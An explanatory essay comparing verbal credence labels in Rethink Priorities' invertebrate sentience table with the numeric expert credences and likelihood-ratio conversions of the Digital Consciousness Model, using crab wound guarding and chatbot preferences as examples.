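# Verbal labels and numeric credences for rating single indicators of sentience

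## What a rating of a sentience indicator records

Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience. No instrument detects it directly in an octopus, a bee or a computer program, so researchers draw up a list of indicators, which are properties whose presence in an animal or system counts as evidence for or against sentience. A rating is a recorded judgement of whether the animal or system has a particular indicator.

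The research organisation Rethink Priorities has produced two large sets of ratings in different formats. Its *Invertebrate sentience table*, from 2019, covers 53 indicators across 18 groups of organisms, from honey bees and octopuses to plants and humans. Most cells hold a verbal label, such as "lean yes", which stands for a range of probabilities. The second set belongs to a statistical model for AI systems and animals, which Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They assign a probability to each of 206 indicators, mostly by asking experts, and the model converts these into a probability that the AI system or animal is conscious.

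### Sentience, consciousness and valence

Rethink Priorities uses "sentience", "subjective experience" and "phenomenal consciousness" as synonyms in the essay that explains the invertebrate table. By this definition, a creature is sentient if and only if being that creature feels like something. Shiller and colleagues define consciousness the same way and distinguish it from access consciousness, which is roughly the availability of information for reasoning and report. A system could in principle have a lot of access consciousness without experiencing anything.

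Moral philosophers often use "sentience" more narrowly, to mean valenced experience, which is experience that feels good or bad, such as pain. Every creature with valenced experience is sentient in the broad sense, but a creature could conceivably experience colours without anything feeling good or bad to it. Rethink Priorities adopted the broad definition but chose its 53 indicators for their relevance to valenced experience, so the distinction affects how to read its table. Opioid receptors are fairly direct evidence about valenced experience, because opioids can dull the unpleasantness of pain while leaving the sensation in place. Skill at navigation is evidence about pain only insofar as it is evidence about consciousness in general.

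The two projects use the word "feature" differently. In the invertebrate table, it means an indicator. In the Digital Consciousness Model, it means something more general, such as selective attention or intelligence, at a level between the indicators and the conclusion about consciousness.

### A crab's wound and a chatbot's choices

Fishers sometimes remove a brown crab's claw by twisting it off. Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio (2021), in *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, describe wound guarding in crabs after experimenters removed a claw this way. The crabs picked at the wound and held their remaining claw over it when an intact crab confronted them.

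Wound guarding counts as evidence of possible pain because pain is expected to do more than nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli. Nearly all animals have nerve cells that respond to damage, and many can pull away by reflex without feeling anything. Such a reflex ends the immediate damage, but pain should have some further benefit, such as helping an injury heal or preventing the next one. The biologist Robert Elwood therefore proposed guarding as a good indicator of possible pain, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a 2025 review of work on crustaceans. Rethink Priorities is slightly more cautious. It groups wound guarding with limping, rubbing and licking under "protective behavior", takes the group as evidence that an animal knows of its injury, and gives more credit to animals that learn from the encounter.

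The AI example is the Digital Consciousness Model's "consistent preferences" indicator, which is whether a system shows stable patterns of choice, preferring or avoiding certain kinds of activity or state across different contexts. One could offer a chatbot the same pairs of tasks many times, reworded and reordered, and count what it picks, but the count would not settle whether the indicator is present. Whether the chatbot *prefers* anything depends partly on one's theory of preferences, as Shiller and colleagues point out. Whether its pattern is consistent depends on what counts as the same chatbot after someone changes its standing instructions or the setting that controls how random its output is. Experts on language models can therefore disagree about whether the indicator is there at all, while biologists who disagree about what the crab's behavior shows can still agree on what it did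 with its claw.

### Four questions in one cell

A cell in a table of indicators looks like the answer to a single question. At least four are in play.

| Question | Name for the answer | Wound guarding in brown crabs | Consistent preferences in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system have the property? | Presence, held with some credence | Do these crabs guard wounds? | Does it favour some activities across contexts? |
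| How much of it? | Degree of presence | At every injury, or only with a rival nearby? | In nearly every context, or in slightly more than half? |
| How good is the evidence? | Weight of evidence | How many crabs, in how many laboratories, with what controls? | How many prompts, on how many versions of the model? |
| How strongly does the property bear on sentience? | Diagnostic strength | Could an animal that feels nothing guard a wound just as well? | Could training on human text produce the pattern without any experience? |

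Weight of evidence is probably the easiest of these to leave out of a rating. Suppose two investigators both think a species is as likely as not to have some property. One has found no studies, and the other has read twenty that conflict. Both would write down 0.5, even though a single good new experiment should change the first investigator's credence a lot and the second's very little.

Rethink Priorities encountered mixed evidence on the mirror test. In this test, an experimenter secretly marks an animal with a dot that it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches the dot on its body. A study had recently reported that a small fish, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, passes, which would make it the first animal outside birds and mammals to do so. The sample was small and the finding controversial. The test is also a doubtful measure of self-recognition, since dogs, which rely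 mostly on smell and hearing, repeatedly fail it. A rater has to combine doubts about the fish, the study and the test into a single entry.

Diagnostic strength is a different sort of thing, because it belongs to the property and not to the animal. Rethink Priorities suspected that its indicators differ enormously here and that some might provide no evidence of valenced experience at all, but it assigned no weights, judging the task too ambitious for the time it had. It did collect material that helps a reader to do so. The table has a column on whether humans can perform each behaviour unconsciously, and it includes organisms that few people think are conscious. There is some evidence, for instance, that plants learn by association. A reader who is sure that plants feel nothing then has a reason to discount associative learning in bees. (A reader who is less sure could move slightly the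 other way, and think better of plants.)

### From an indicator to a probability of sentience

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A rating records the credence that a system has a given indicator. This is easy to confuse with the credence that the system is sentient, which is what people ultimately want. Getting from the first credence to the second takes some probability theory.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

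posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior probability that a system is conscious is 1/6, and an indicator has a likelihood ratio of 3. The prior odds are 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 0.2, and observing the indicator multiplies them by 3, giving posterior odds of 0.6. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, which is a bit more than double the prior but still below one half.

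A head count gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 600 systems are conscious, and 60% of the conscious ones and 20% of the others have the indicator, which makes the ratio 3. Then 60 conscious and 100 non-conscious systems have it, and 60 out of 160 is 0.375. If a system lacks the indicator, the probability that it is conscious falls to about 0.09, because only 40 of the 440 systems without it are conscious. The ratio of 3 does not determine this second figure, and an indicator can be strong evidence when present but almost no evidence when absent. Rates of 30% and 10% also have a ratio of 3, but absence then lowers the probability only to about 0.13.

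Both inputs come from the Digital Consciousness Model, which uses a prior of 1/6 for every system and, before some further adjustments, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 for "moderate support". Shiller and colleagues chose 1/6 partly because it spreads the results for different systems far enough apart to see, and they do not claim that it is correct. With a prior of one half, the same likelihood ratio would have produced 0.75.

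These calculations assume that we know whether the indicator is present. We usually don't know this for a crab, and especially not for a chatbot, so the rating has to reflect that uncertainty.

### Ticks and blanks

An older format omits uncertainty. In *Defining and Assessing Animal Pain* (2014), Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues proposed two broad requirements for pain. An animal should respond differently to harmful and harmless stimuli, and a painful event should change its later motivation, for example by making it accept a disadvantage to get a painkiller. They divided these requirements into 17 criteria and applied them to seven taxa (biological groups): mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles together, fish, cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), decapods (crabs, lobsters and crayfish) and insects. A taxon got a tick for a criterion if at least one of its species met it.

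*Defining pain and painful sentience in animals* (Walters 2018) reproduces the table. Mammals have all 17 ticks, birds and fish 16 each, decapods 14, cephalopods 12, amphibians and reptiles 9, and insects 8. Rethink Priorities thought it the most comprehensive and authoritative table in the literature, but explained why these counts should not be read as a ranking of animals by pain.

Insects alone number more than six million species, and no single species can represent them all. A more serious problem is that a full column in the table doesn't show that any one species meets every criterion. Sneddon (2015), in *Pain in aquatic animals*, states that an animal must meet the criteria "in their totality" to count as capable of pain. That standard applies to one kind of animal at a time, while a column pools different kinds. If 17 insect species each met only one criterion, a different one in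 every case, the insect column would be full even though no species met more than one.

Pooling can mislead in practice too. In Sneddon's 2015 version of the table, one column covers all terrestrial vertebrates, and its entry for giving something up to get pain relief is "yes". A footnote adds that nobody has yet shown this in amphibians, birds or reptiles, so the "yes" rests on mammals. Walters' copy of the 2014 table marks birds as meeting the same criterion, and a tick can't record that disagreement.

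A blank is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the animals failed a test or that nobody ran one. Decapods have no ticks for giving themselves painkillers, for accepting a penalty to get them, or for learning which cues signal relief. Passantino and colleagues note that nobody had reported testing decapods for any of these. The score of 14 out of 17 therefore meant that decapods had met all 14 of the indicators tested. Sneddon's later version improves on this by using "not yet" where evidence is lacking.

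Ticks also make the criteria look equally important, but Walters calls the 17 criteria "reasonable but not equally informative". Researchers have found central processing of harmful stimuli in even the simplest animals they have examined, so by itself it is probably weak evidence of conscious pain. Accepting a disadvantage to avoid a stimulus is more informative, since it measures how strongly the animal wants to get away.

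Rethink Priorities also objected that 17 criteria are too few, because the shorter the list, the more a researcher must rely on a theory of consciousness to decide what goes on it. Its own table therefore has 53 indicators. The table also uses narrower taxa, including a single species of fruit fly and a single genus of honey bees, but it keeps the one-species rule. Where research was thin, Rethink Priorities had to accept broad groups, including spiders, an order of about 45,000 species, and the whole plant kingdom. The few plants that move fast enough for people to see are over-represented in the plant group. Rethink Priorities admits that its criticism of the older table therefore applies to parts of the newer one.

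The tick table is still useful for showing what researchers have and have not found, and Sneddon and colleagues used their review to propose studies that would fill the gaps. But counting the ticks in a column and treating the total as a verdict is misleading. Even a well-founded tick shows only that at least one species in the group has the property, and it doesn't indicate how confident anyone is in that finding.

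Both Rethink Priorities projects record that missing confidence in the cell, the invertebrate table in a few words and the Digital Consciousness Model as a number. The better scale for a single indicator may depend on how the rating will be used. A few words may suit someone looking up what biologists know about crabs, but a calculation needs a number for every indicator.

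## Verbal labels in the invertebrate sentience table

The brown crab's wound guarding falls under the cell for crabs and protective behavior in Rethink Priorities' table. For each cell, the researchers searched the scientific literature for studies of the indicator in that group of organisms, then decided whether the studies were good enough to justify any judgment. If they were, the researchers judged how likely it was that the group has the indicator and chose the matching label. They linked the studies to the cell, often adding a quotation or a comment.

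Relevant studies were hard to find because few biologists set out to study invertebrate welfare. Research on how cockroaches remember places may bear on whether cockroaches are conscious, but someone who searches for "invertebrate welfare" won't find it. For protective behavior in crabs, Rethink Priorities cites a researcher's personal communication about brown crabs touching their wounds. It also cites an experiment by Dyuizen and colleagues (2012), who injected formalin, an irritant, into one claw of shore crabs. The crabs shook and rubbed the claw and used it much less. Under the table's one-species rule, either report could count for crabs as a whole, even though they concern different species.

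This evidence points towards "yes". The strength of that "yes" depends on how much the rater trusts a personal communication and whether rubbing an irritated claw counts as protecting it.

The table has 53 rows and 18 columns of organisms, for a total of 954 cells. Twelve columns are for invertebrates: honey bees, ants, cockroaches, fruit flies, spiders, crabs, crayfish, octopuses, sea hares (a kind of sea slug), earthworms, moon jellyfish and *C. elegans* (a worm about 1.5 mm long). The other six, included for comparison, are for cows, chickens, humans, plants, protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as amoebas) and prokaryotes (bacteria and similar organisms). A few rows, such as neuron count and average lifespan, contain figures or short comments instead of labels. According to *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience* (Schukraft, 2019), the whole project ran from May 2018 to June 2019.

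### Four labels and their ranges

Where the researchers found direct evidence, they used one of four labels. Rethink Priorities defines each as a rough range of credences, or "credence bucket".

| Label | Credence that the organisms have the indicator |
|---|---|
| Likely no | 0% to 25% |
| Lean no | 25% to 50% |
| Lean yes | 50% to 75% |
| Likely yes | 75% to 100% |

Cells without direct evidence have "unknown" or "not observed" instead.

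The definitions turn the labels into coarse probabilities. "Lean yes" can mean quite different things in ordinary speech, but in this table it means that the raters put the chance that an animal has the indicator between one half and three quarters. A reader who would put it at 90% therefore knows that they disagree with the raters.

Neighbouring buckets share their boundaries, so a credence of exactly 25%, 50% or 75% fits two labels, and Rethink Priorities doesn't specify which one to use. This hardly matters at 25% and 75%, because the ranges are only rough. It matters more at 50%, because no label means "evenly balanced". A rater who has read conflicting studies and can't choose between them has to write "lean yes" or "lean no", and readers will reasonably take that as an opinion.

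### Extent and calibration

Rethink Priorities warns that a label represents its position on whether an animal has an indicator, not necessarily the extent to which the animal has it. The difference matters for centralised information processing, which means bringing together information from different senses. Octopuses have the most complex central nervous system of any known invertebrate, although Rethink Priorities notes that two thirds of their neurons are in their arms, which can move, taste and touch independently. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but some of its circuits suggest a degree of centralisation. A rater could reasonably be confident that both animals centralise information to some extent, and label both "likely yes". A reader who took that label to mean "a lot" would greatly overestimate how much the worm centralises information.

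The other warning is that the credences are "not necessarily well-calibrated in all cases". Raters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. If the table's raters are well calibrated, the organisms should turn out to have the indicator in between half and three quarters of the cells marked "lean yes". Checking this would require later research to settle many of those cells.

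Rethink Priorities says it has doubts because biologists have studied some animals and some indicators far more than others. It also suspects that journals prefer surprising results. A study that finds an unexpected ability in an insect is probably easier to publish than one that finds nothing, which would push the labels towards "yes". Rethink Priorities expects future research to overturn some of its conclusions about invertebrate behavior.

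### Sample cells for worms, bees and ants

One row covers whether recreational drugs affect an organism similarly to how they affect humans. Topper and colleagues (2014) exposed *C. elegans* to alcohol and found that the worms moved and fed with less inhibition. They compared this with the disinhibition that alcohol causes in other animals, including primates. On this basis, Rethink Priorities' *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 2* concludes that the worm has the indicator.

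The criterion was easy to meet, since a humanlike reaction to one drug was enough, even if the worm reacts to every other drug in a completely different way. Rethink Priorities hadn't decided in advance which reactions would count as similar, and relied on what the experimenters said about similarity. So even a high credence in this cell would only be a high credence that at least one recreational drug changes the worm's behavior in a roughly humanlike way.

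Giving itself painkillers is the only indicator for which Rethink Priorities reports negative evidence in the honey bee. Groening and colleagues (2017) gave injured bees access to a solution containing morphine. The injured bees ate more, probably because an immune response uses energy, but they showed no greater preference for the morphine. However, Nuñez and colleagues (1983) found that morphine seems to dull bees' response to electric shocks. That result belongs to a separate row, on whether painkillers affect the animal as they affect humans, so a bee can get a "no" in one row and a "yes" in the other.

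A rater can be sure that these bees failed this test but much less sure that bees never seek out painkillers, which is what "no" means in this row. The bees might have failed because morphine tastes bad to them or because it doesn't relieve that kind of injury.

Bees and worms also differ on nociceptors, the nerve cells that specialise in detecting harmful stimuli. Researchers have mapped them precisely in *C. elegans*, but nobody knows whether honey bees have them. The worm therefore does better than the bee on a very basic indicator, though few people would conclude that the worm is more likely to feel pain. Rethink Priorities partly deals with this by having two rows for nociception. The strict definition requires researchers to have identified nociceptors, while the loose one requires only that the organism can respond to potentially damaging stimuli, which all 12 invertebrate groups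 can do.

The evidence that bees monitor their own uncertainty is more debatable. Perry and Barron (2013) trained honey bees to tell visual stimuli apart, rewarding correct choices with sugar and punishing mistakes with bitter quinine. The bees could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the task was difficult, which improved their success rate. Rethink Priorities calls the result partial evidence that bees could be aware of how certain they are. But the bees might simply have learned that some displays tend to lead to quinine. The doubt is mostly about what the behavior shows, so running the same experiment on more bees wouldn't remove it.

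The ant's cell for self-recognition shows how much can depend on whether the data are judged sufficient. Cammaerts and Cammaerts (2015) reported that ants with a blue dot on their heads tried to clean it off in front of a mirror. Rethink Priorities knew of the study but kept the cell at "unknown" because the journal was potentially predatory (predatory journals charge authors and do little checking) and because it had found no other evidence. When a reader asked whether it had missed the study, the team promised to add a comment explaining this.

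The decision seems reasonable, because critics pointed out that the ants might have detected the dye chemically and the published methods left out crucial details. But "unknown" officially meant that the researchers had found no direct or indirect evidence, and in this case they had found some but didn't trust it. Without the comment, a reader would assume that nobody had ever tested ants with a mirror.

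### Can humans do it unconsciously?

An animal or a person pulling away from harm may be showing only a reflex. Some comatose patients, for example, withdraw a leg when a doctor pinches the skin.

Rethink Priorities therefore also asked whether each indicator can operate unconsciously in humans, and recorded the answers in a separate column with the same labels. A "yes" in an animal's column counts in favour of that animal's sentience, but it is weaker evidence if the indicator also has a "yes" in the human column.

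If a behavior doesn't require consciousness, non-conscious creatures are more likely to show it, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of conscious creatures and 80% of non-conscious ones move away from harmful stimuli. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Seeing a creature move away would then raise the probability that it is conscious from a prior of 1/6, or about 0.17, to only about 0.18. All 12 invertebrate groups move away from harmful stimuli, according to Rethink Priorities, and so do some plants. The row's positive ratings are therefore very weak evidence about which of these organisms are sentient.

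Filling the column required a definition of "unconscious". Waldhorn (2019), in *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, treats a process as conscious if people can claim it as intentional, and can report it and act on it with verifiable accuracy. She treats it as unconscious if they can neither claim it as intentional nor be aware of it. On these criteria, the indicators most likely to occur unconsciously are all the reactions to harmful stimuli except fighting back, and some forms of learning, including habituation (responding less to a repeated stimulus), classical conditioning (learning that one stimulus predicts another) and learning to avoid a taste. *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 3* likewise finds that simple learning doesn't appear to be good evidence of sentience.

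Some less reflexive behavior is also doubtful evidence of sentience. In laboratory studies, people addicted to cocaine have favored intravenous doses too small for them to feel, while denying any preference. An animal that keeps choosing a drugged drink might therefore not be enjoying it.

A "yes" in the column means only that humans *can* do something unconsciously. Sleepwalkers have found their way around, used tools and, in at least one case, driven a car, but these cases are rare, and people normally do such things while conscious. Waldhorn quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who compares such findings to showing that you can hot-wire a car, which doesn't prove that keys are useless. The evidence for the more sophisticated unconscious abilities is also weaker. Much of it comes from priming experiments, in which a stimulus influences people without their realising it, and several well-known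 priming results have failed to replicate.

Applying the ratings to animals adds another uncertainty. Waldhorn acknowledges that a response that is unconscious in humans may be conscious in a species whose survival depends on it in a different way. Doing something unconsciously also differs from never having been conscious at all. The sleepwalking driver learned to drive while awake, so his case is weak evidence that a creature without any experiences could learn to do the same.

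Dawkins, in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing which animals are sentient*, argues that many complex behaviors occur without sentience even in humans, and that it remains very doubtful whether crabs are sentient. If she is right, the problem extends well beyond reflexes. Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023), in *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience*, suggest that demonstrating sentience in a system requires demonstrating both conscious and unconscious processing in it. On this approach, an ability that humans can exercise both consciously and unconsciously may be a good one to study, provided that conscious and unconscious use have different effects that researchers can look for in animals.

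### Comparing and checking cells

The labels make comparison quick. Using the table's filters, a reader can see which indicators octopuses share with cows, and then compare octopuses with plants, without knowing any probability theory. One reader also asked for an overall sentience score, which Rethink Priorities did not provide.

The sources are attached to the cells, so readers can also check a rating, which is probably the table's greatest strength. Someone who reads the alcohol study on *C. elegans* and finds it unconvincing can ignore that cell and still use the rest of the column.

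A label doesn't show where in its range a credence falls. Credences of 76% and 99% both become "likely yes", although the first leaves a chance of about one in four that the organisms lack the indicator and the second leaves one in a hundred. The comments can explain why a case is doubtful, but they don't give the credence. In its written summaries, Rethink Priorities also merges "lean yes" with "likely yes", so a credence just above 50% counts as much as one near 100%. Counting this way, it reports positive evidence for 63.3% of indicators in honey bees and 40.8% in *C. elegans*.

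The procedure also needs a literature to search and indicators that suit the subject. Early in the project, the team started a spreadsheet rating a few robots and AI programs on the same 53 indicators. They set it aside because it required too many subjective judgements, and because they worried that a method designed for invertebrates wouldn't work for anything non-biological.

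## Numeric credences in the Digital Consciousness Model

The Digital Consciousness Model needs even more subjective judgements than the abandoned spreadsheet of robots and AI programs did, but Shiller and colleagues asked outside experts to make most of them and to state each one as a probability. An expert who is fairly sure that a chatbot can plan several steps ahead might answer 0.8, while one who has often watched it fail might answer 0.3. The mean of the answers becomes the rating for each of the 206 indicators.

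In an early post about the model's design, Rethink Priorities explained why it wanted the model to produce probabilities of consciousness. A probability helps people weigh the risk of mistreating a conscious system against the risk of wasting concern on an unconscious one. It also lets a company or government choose a threshold at which precautions should begin, and lets critics say which number they would change. The team said it would rather aim for "rough verisimilitude" than precision.

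These are reasons to put a probability on consciousness, but they don't by themselves require a probability for every indicator. The indicator credences let the calculation account for the experts' doubts. Without them, it would have to treat every indicator as definitely present or absent.

### Who answered, and for which systems

Shiller and colleagues recruited people by email for their knowledge of what the systems can do. These people weren't necessarily experts on machine or animal consciousness. Those who completed the whole survey were paid. The modellers themselves answered questions with obvious answers, such as whether a system consists mainly of carbon compounds.

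The modellers describe an appendix to their paper as the full list of 206 indicators with the survey question for each, but it contains only about 140. The missing indicators include the carbon question and performance on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning in AI systems. The modellers don't explain the gap, but perhaps they filled in more of the answers than their description suggests.

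The model covers four systems, and the amount of data varies a lot between them:

| System | Source of the indicator ratings |
|---|---|
| Large language models of 2024 | 16 expert surveys, 6 complete and 10 partial |
| Chickens | 2 complete expert surveys |
| Humans | The modellers' own answers |
| ELIZA | The modellers' own answers |

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and following a fixed script.

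With samples this small, one expert can change the mean substantially. Suppose one expert switches from 0.1 to 0.9 on an indicator. For language models, the mean rises by 0.05 if all 16 experts answered that question, and by 0.13 if only the six with complete surveys did. For chickens, which only two experts rated, it rises by 0.4.

Such data can still show large differences. If the mean for an indicator were 0.9 for chickens and 0.1 for language models, one more expert rating for each couldn't reverse the order. But a difference between 0.5 and 0.6 could easily be due to who happened to reply. More replies wouldn't remove that problem, because people who answer an email about AI consciousness may differ from those who ignore it. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that collecting expert data was a bottleneck. For future versions, they recommend an explicit sampling strategy, tests of whether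 the sample is large enough, demographic data on the respondents, and checks on whether subgroups give different results.

Taking the mean made it easier for the modellers to use the partial surveys, but the averages for different indicators then come from different groups of people. If language models score higher on planning than on navigation, that could be because more generous raters happened to answer the planning question. Running the model separately for each of the six people who answered every question would avoid this problem and show how much the result depends on the choice of rater. The modellers have left that for later work.

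The category "2024 LLMs" is another source of noise. Shiller and colleagues mean leading models of that year, excluding the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their examples are GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the last is a reasoning model released in 2025. An expert who had it in mind could reasonably give higher credences for planning than one thinking of GPT-4. The invertebrate table has a somewhat similar problem with spiders, where a single column covers thousands of species.

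The modellers answered the survey questions about humans and ELIZA themselves because they considered the answers uncontroversial enough. That seems right for ELIZA but is less clear for humans, because one survey question is whether the system keeps explicit representations of its own attention, separate from the attention itself. According to attention schema theory, human brains do this and consciousness depends on it, but it is one of many competing theories.

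Humans and ELIZA also serve as a check on the model, which should give humans a high probability of consciousness and ELIZA a low one. It does, but the people who built the model also supplied the data for both, so the check is weaker than it would be with independent raters.

### Same facts, different numbers

Some of the survey questions are plainly factual. One is whether the system has been "trained using reinforcement learning methods with explicit reward signals". In reinforcement learning, a program receives a score for what it does and is adjusted to score higher. The companies behind the leading chatbots have described using it, so experts who know this should all answer close to 1. An expert who answers 0.4 probably hasn't read how the companies train their models, and someone could correct the mistake by sending a link.

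Other questions involve a matter of degree. One is whether the system shows "meaningful variation in its responses when presented with the same or similar stimuli". Two experts might watch a chatbot answer the same question 100 times, with different wording each time but the same point in 95 of the answers. The first expert might say 0.9 because varied wording is enough, while the second says 0.2 because only a change in content would be meaningful. They agree about all 100 answers and differ only over how much variation the question requires. The question on navigation begins with "How well", so an expert has to decide what level of skill would count as having the indicator before a probability makes sense as an answer.

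The answer to the consistent preferences question depends on how an expert interprets "preferring". Suppose a chatbot chooses to write poems rather than sort addresses in 80% of trials, regardless of how the experimenter words the offer. An expert who thinks a preference is just a stable tendency to choose might answer 0.9. Another might answer 0.1 because they think preferring something requires wanting it, and they doubt that a chatbot wants anything.

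The mean is 0.5, the same as if both experts had said they had no idea. More trials would help experts who had no idea, but not these two, who already agree on how the chatbot behaves and disagree about what preferences are. Averaging their credences makes this disagreement look like uncertainty about the chatbot.

Shiller and colleagues call indicators like this "theory-laden" and say that some theory-ladenness is unavoidable at this stage. Their main worry is bias. People who think machines can't be conscious may also tend to hold demanding views of what counts as a preference, and so give low credences for this indicator. Their opinion about machine consciousness would then influence the evidence that the model uses to estimate it.

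The effect could be especially awkward for the "simple valence" stance, one of 13 under which the model runs its calculation separately. The stances are theories of consciousness or looser views about what counts as evidence for it. The simple valence stance treats signs that a system finds things good or bad, such as consistent preferences, as evidence of consciousness. It deliberately takes these signs at face value, even though a chatbot may only be imitating the humans whose writing it learned from. An expert who lowers a credence because of possible imitation therefore brings back the scepticism that this stance was meant to set aside.

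Rethink Priorities originally had more concrete indicators in mind. In the design post, it described indicators as aspects of a system that researchers could test now or in the near future, and that were easier to verify than the general capacities they stood for. Its example was whether a language model can count the tokens (the fragments of words that it processes) in a piece of text. This might indicate a form of introspection, since the model could only do it reliably by looking back at its own processing. Each text has a correct token count, so two experts who had seen the test results would have little to disagree about.

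The final list does contain questions of this kind. One is whether researchers could design a probe that detects, from a system's internal activity, that it is pursuing a particular goal, such as getting a user to say the word "canary". A credence works well here because the question is about the result of an experiment that someone could run. But another question on the list is whether a system understands emotions in a way that goes beyond "simple pattern matching", and it's hard to think of an experiment that would settle this for people who disagree about what understanding is.

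Shiller and colleagues suggest two partial remedies, which are to recruit experts with varied views about machine consciousness, or no views, and to measure how closely each expert's ratings track their prior opinion on whether machines can be conscious. They also considered treating the experts' answers as evidence about an indicator instead of as direct input. The model would then need estimates of how likely experts are to give a rating such as 0.9 when the indicator is present and when it is absent. They had no principled way to choose those probabilities, and with so few experts the choice would have greatly influenced the outcome.

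An easier test may be possible with the existing answers, because the list contains two nearly identical questions on whether a system represents itself differently from how it represents others. Comparing each expert's two answers would give a rough idea of how much their numbers vary for no good reason.

### Words for diagnostic strength

The model also needs a diagnostic strength for every link, from each indicator to the general features it is evidence for, and from each feature to consciousness under each stance. Shiller and colleagues expressed these strengths with verbal labels instead of numbers. They chose the labels themselves, drawing on a literature review and conversations with specialists for the stances.

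Each link in the model gets two labels. "Support" is how many times more common a feature is among conscious systems than among non-conscious ones. "Demandingness" is how rare the feature is among non-conscious systems, given as the odds that such a system lacks it. Language ability, for instance, would be demanding if very few non-conscious systems had it. The same definitions apply to links between indicators and features, with the indicator in place of the feature and the feature in place of consciousness.

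Both scales have nine points, with a neutral point in the middle and four steps on either side. Support runs from overwhelming support down to overwhelming "countersupport", for features that count against consciousness. Demandingness runs from overwhelmingly demanding to overwhelmingly undemanding. The same four ratios apply on both scales, and for demandingness they translate into percentages:

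| Strength of label | Ratio | Non-conscious systems with a demanding feature | Non-conscious systems with an undemanding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Moderate | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| Strong | 8 | 11% | 89% |
| Overwhelming | 50 | 2% | 98% |

At the neutral point, the ratio is 1 and half of non-conscious systems have the feature.

The two labels can conflict. If half of non-conscious systems have a feature, it can be at most twice as common among conscious systems, so a ratio of 50 is impossible. The modellers therefore first convert demandingness into a pair of numbers that works like a tally of non-conscious systems with and without the feature, rather than using the ratios directly. For a moderately demanding feature, the tally is 3 with and 9 without, so 25% have it.

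The Digital Consciousness Model calculates the tally for conscious systems by multiplying the "with" number by the support ratio. If the feature is demanding, the model first multiplies the support ratio by 1.5, 3 or 8 for moderately, strongly or overwhelmingly demanding features. The stated reason is an intuition that the presence of a demanding feature should count for more. Moderate support for a moderately demanding feature is therefore 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the tally becomes 13.5 with and 9 without, or 60% with. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 25%, or 2.4, when the feature is present, and 40% divided by 75%, or about 0.53, when it is absent.

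Finally, they rescale each tally to add up to ten. This keeps the percentages the same but makes them fairly uncertain in the model, as if they came from a sample of only ten systems.

The support label alone is a poor guide to how much a feature counts. Shiller and colleagues report that overwhelming support gives a likelihood ratio of 45 for an overwhelmingly demanding feature but only 2 for a neutral one. Weak support for an overwhelmingly demanding feature gives 9.8, more than the 8.5 that overwhelming support gives for a strongly demanding one.

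Something similar happens within the simple valence stance. Applying the conversion to three of its features gives these approximate ratios:

| Feature | Support | Demandingness | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating things as good or bad | Strong | Strongly demanding | 6.8 | 0.28 |
| Being an organism | Weak | Strongly demanding | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| Having a body it can control | Moderate | Moderately undemanding | 1.2 | 0.40 |

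The Digital Consciousness Model gives being an organism "weak" support and having a body "moderate" support, yet finding that a system is an organism raises the probability of consciousness much more than finding that it has a body. A reader who saw only the support labels would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. Having a body matters mainly when it is missing, which is reasonable for a feature that most non-conscious systems are assumed to have anyway.

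To test whether they needed so many labels, the modellers also reran 11 of the stances with five points on each scale instead of nine, merging "overwhelming" into "strong" and "moderate" into "weak". The evidence still pointed in the same direction for each system, and the systems kept roughly the same order, but the results were often less extreme. Under global workspace theory, which links consciousness to information that the whole system can use, the probability for humans fell from about 0.80 to 0.4, and for chickens from about 0.57 to 0.3.

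Shiller and colleagues take this as a sign that a five-point scale loses important detail. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of having fewer labels, because each merger also replaced a stronger label with a weaker one. Weaker evidence would have produced less extreme results even with the same number of labels. Merging "strong" into "overwhelming" and "weak" into "moderate" would be a useful comparison.

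### The 2026 update

In a note on the first page of their paper, Shiller and colleagues point to an interactive article that *The Economist* published on 20 August 2026. The article uses the same model and indicators, but with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version of the model. Shiller and colleagues don't explain in the paper how the calibration works, how many experts supplied the new data, or which systems those experts rated, but they refer readers to a recorded talk for more details. The samples of 16 and 2 surveys describe only the data behind the original results.

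"Calibration" here could mean correcting for experts whose credences are too high or too low, or adjusting the ratios behind the verbal labels until the model produces sensible results for familiar cases. Nobody can calibrate the final probabilities against known cases, except perhaps for humans. Calibrating the indicator credences is more promising, at least for questions such as whether a goal can be detected from internal activity, where an experiment could show who was right. For credences about consistent preferences, the experts would first have to agree on what a preference is.

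## Whether degree of presence and confidence need separate scales

Experts who agreed on what a preference is could still give different credences, because consistency comes in degrees. A chatbot might choose poems over address lists in 55% of trials or in 95%. At 70%, it isn't obvious whether the chatbot has consistent preferences. An expert who answers 0.7 might be 70% sure that the chatbot's choices are consistent enough to count, or quite sure that they are about 70% consistent.

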